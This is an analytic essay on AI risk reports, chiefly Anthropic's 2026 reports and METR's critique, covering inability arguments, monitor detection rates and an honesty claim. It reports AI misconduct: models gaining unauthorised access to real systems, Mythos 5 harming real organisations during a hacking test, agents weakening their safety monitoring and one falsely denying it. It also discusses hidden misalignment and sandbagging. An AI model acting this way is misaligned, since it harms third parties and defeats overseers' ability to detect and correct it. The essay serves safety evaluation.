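At 70% reliability per step, a report that put the risk of sabotage below 0.1% would be right about both the model with good dispositions and the model that always tries. But if its authors credited good dispositions when the model actually always tries, they would expect the next model to be safe too. If that model were 90% reliable per step, they would underestimate the risk by a factor of a thousand. When sabotage takes only one step, inability gives little protection even at 70% reliability.

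Greater capability directly weakens the argument that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm. It doesn't necessarily make the model more inclined to cause harm, although the training that produced the capability might. However, inability is usually easier to test than disposition, and a developer can say in advance which capability would invalidate the argument.

### What Anthropic argued

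Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February. It attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

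The report covers eight ways a model's actions could lead to catastrophe, including undermining safety research, planting weaknesses in code for later models to use, and copying itself out of Anthropic's control. It then divides misalignment that arises naturally into three kinds.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about it | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
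| Unknown, severe, and limited to certain contexts | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

For the last kind, Anthropic mainly argues that the models don't have it. It gives four reasons: experience with earlier models, experiments in which models were deliberately trained to be misaligned, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. The misaligned behaviour in the experiments was not subtle, so Anthropic expects it would notice misalignment that arose unintentionally.

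These arguments depend on the models' inability as well as their dispositions. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. If they had such capabilities, a clean assessment would be much weaker evidence of good dispositions. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 also makes a separate claim that the model is unable to undermine its alignment assessment, partly because it is unreliable on complex tasks.

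An assumption shared by all the reasons for believing a system safe can matter more than the number of reasons. Suppose the initial probability that a model is pervasively misaligned is 10%, and each of four independent findings is three times as likely if it isn't. Together, the findings lower the probability to about 0.14%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a misaligned model could hide its misalignment well enough to produce all four findings. The probability is then about 1.2%, nearly nine times as high, and almost all of it comes from the case in which the model can hide it. A fifth finding with the same weakness would barely lower the probability.

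Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations. It also acknowledges that the relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

### What METR disputed

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This criticism is serious even if the report's conclusion is correct, because a "low" rating is weak evidence of low risk if the method would probably have produced it either way.

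The disagreement extends to monitoring. For harms that people could still reverse, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably try several times to cause them, that many of these attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, and that the company would catch at least one and respond in time. If a monitor catches 30% of attempts and its mistakes are independent, a model that makes ten attempts would escape detection every time with a probability of about 3%. But if the monitor has a blind spot, the model could use it to escape detection all ten times. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

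Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions. METR's view that limited capability explains most of the safety is a best guess, not an experimental result. Still, Anthropic's argument gives some reason to accept that view, because much of the evidence about dispositions assumes that the models can't evade oversight.

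Anyone planning for the next model should treat the "low" rating as temporary, because it depends on the current model's limited capabilities. The report would be more useful if it named the capability in question, for example: "We consider this risk low mainly because the model rarely completes sabotage tasks of this length undetected. We will stop relying on this reason if the model succeeds in more than 5% of trials." Someone would also have to check that the model isn't deliberately doing badly in those trials.

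### Noticing when inability ends

A threshold is useful only if the developer can tell when a model has crossed it. Anthropic's August report also considers the risk that AI will speed up AI research so much that people lose control of the results. Anthropic treats it as an early warning if progress becomes twice as fast as it was before AI began to accelerate it. It said, with less confidence than before, that its models hadn't reached that point. METR, which had access to extensive private data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

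An earlier dispute shows that a correct claim about what a model cannot do can rest on poor evidence. Anthropic argued in its February report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of model use, and METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the survey's size, wording and coarse answer options. It said that, from the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

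Anthropic was right about Opus 4.6, but that is little reason to trust the same survey about a later model. If the next survey also finds no automation, Anthropic won't yet have the kind of later evidence that confirmed its conclusion about Opus 4.6.

### Failures without an agreed explanation

Developers also have to explain why things go wrong, and a convenient explanation can make a system look safer than it is. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which a misconfigured test environment had given Claude models internet access and they had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Nathan Calvin says Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the misconfiguration best explained the incidents and that they weren't evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the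 letter, and Amodei agreed the company could have handled it better.

The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they attacked what they found there. In a separate test, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. Fixing misconfigurations therefore can't be the whole remedy. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

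According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Only better training would be expected to help in real use.

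OpenAI was more careful in October 2026, when it described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. According to ABC News, OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. That admission is useful to anyone assessing OpenAI's safety, because it keeps a plausible guess from becoming an assumption in the next safety case.

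OpenAI still has to find out whether the agents were only over-persistent or tend to avoid oversight for its own sake. Over-persistent agents would be expected to weaken monitoring only when it gets in the way of a task, while agents that avoid oversight would sometimes weaken it at other times too. Until someone has tested this, a safety case shouldn't depend on monitoring that the monitored agent can change. Other incidents in 2026 went unnoticed for some time, which is another reason for caution.

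### Rewriting an overstated claim

Authors can correct some overstatements just by describing the test accurately. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find weaknesses, had covered only one key component of its monitoring system. A reader of the original could easily have relied on defences that the testers had not attacked.

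Claims about a model's character usually need more work. Suppose a developer writes of our chatbot that "the training made the model honest". The developer had taken 2,000 questions that the chatbot could answer correctly and added a user remark stating a wrong answer to each. The chatbot endorsed the wrong answer 12% of the time before the training and 3% afterwards. A copy given the same amount of ordinary training stayed at 12%.

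At least three explanations fit. The chatbot may have become generally committed to honesty, learned to contradict users, or started deferring less to their opinions. The developer ran two more tests. When users stated the right answer, the chatbot agreed as often as before, which counts against a habit of contradicting them. In 500 tasks where the chatbot had made a mistake and then had to report on its work, it concealed the mistake 100 times before the training and 98 times after. A general commitment to honesty should have reduced that number.

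The developer can now replace the original sentence with these statements:

| Question | Replacement |
|---|---|
| What did the developer measure? | Endorsement of users' false statements fell from 12% to 3% (95% interval 2.3–3.8%). It didn't fall in a copy with the same amount of ordinary training. |
| On what? | 2,000 factual questions in English, each in a single message. |
| Which mechanism does the evidence support? | The chatbot defers less to users' opinions. It still agrees with users who are right, and it conceals its own mistakes about as often as before. The developer doesn't know what changed inside the model. |
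| What does the developer assume? | Real users' false statements resemble the ones in the test, and the chatbot would respond in the same way if it didn't suspect a test. |
| What would make the developer withdraw the claim? | For ordinary use, more than 50 endorsements in a random sample of 1,000 false statements by real users. For the mechanism, the improvement disappearing when users express the same opinions in different words. |

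If the true rate in ordinary use were still 3%, fewer than one in a thousand samples would contain more than 50 endorsements by chance, so the developer couldn't easily dismiss such a result as bad luck. The developer should choose the limit of 50 in advance. The measurements apply only to this version of the chatbot. They establish the first of the four claims distinguished at the start and give some evidence about the third.

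The new wording changes what the developer can argue elsewhere in the safety report. Someone who read that the model was honest might let it work unsupervised and rely on it to report its own errors. The new wording doesn't support that, because the model still concealed about a fifth of its mistakes. A person or a separate program would have to check its work.
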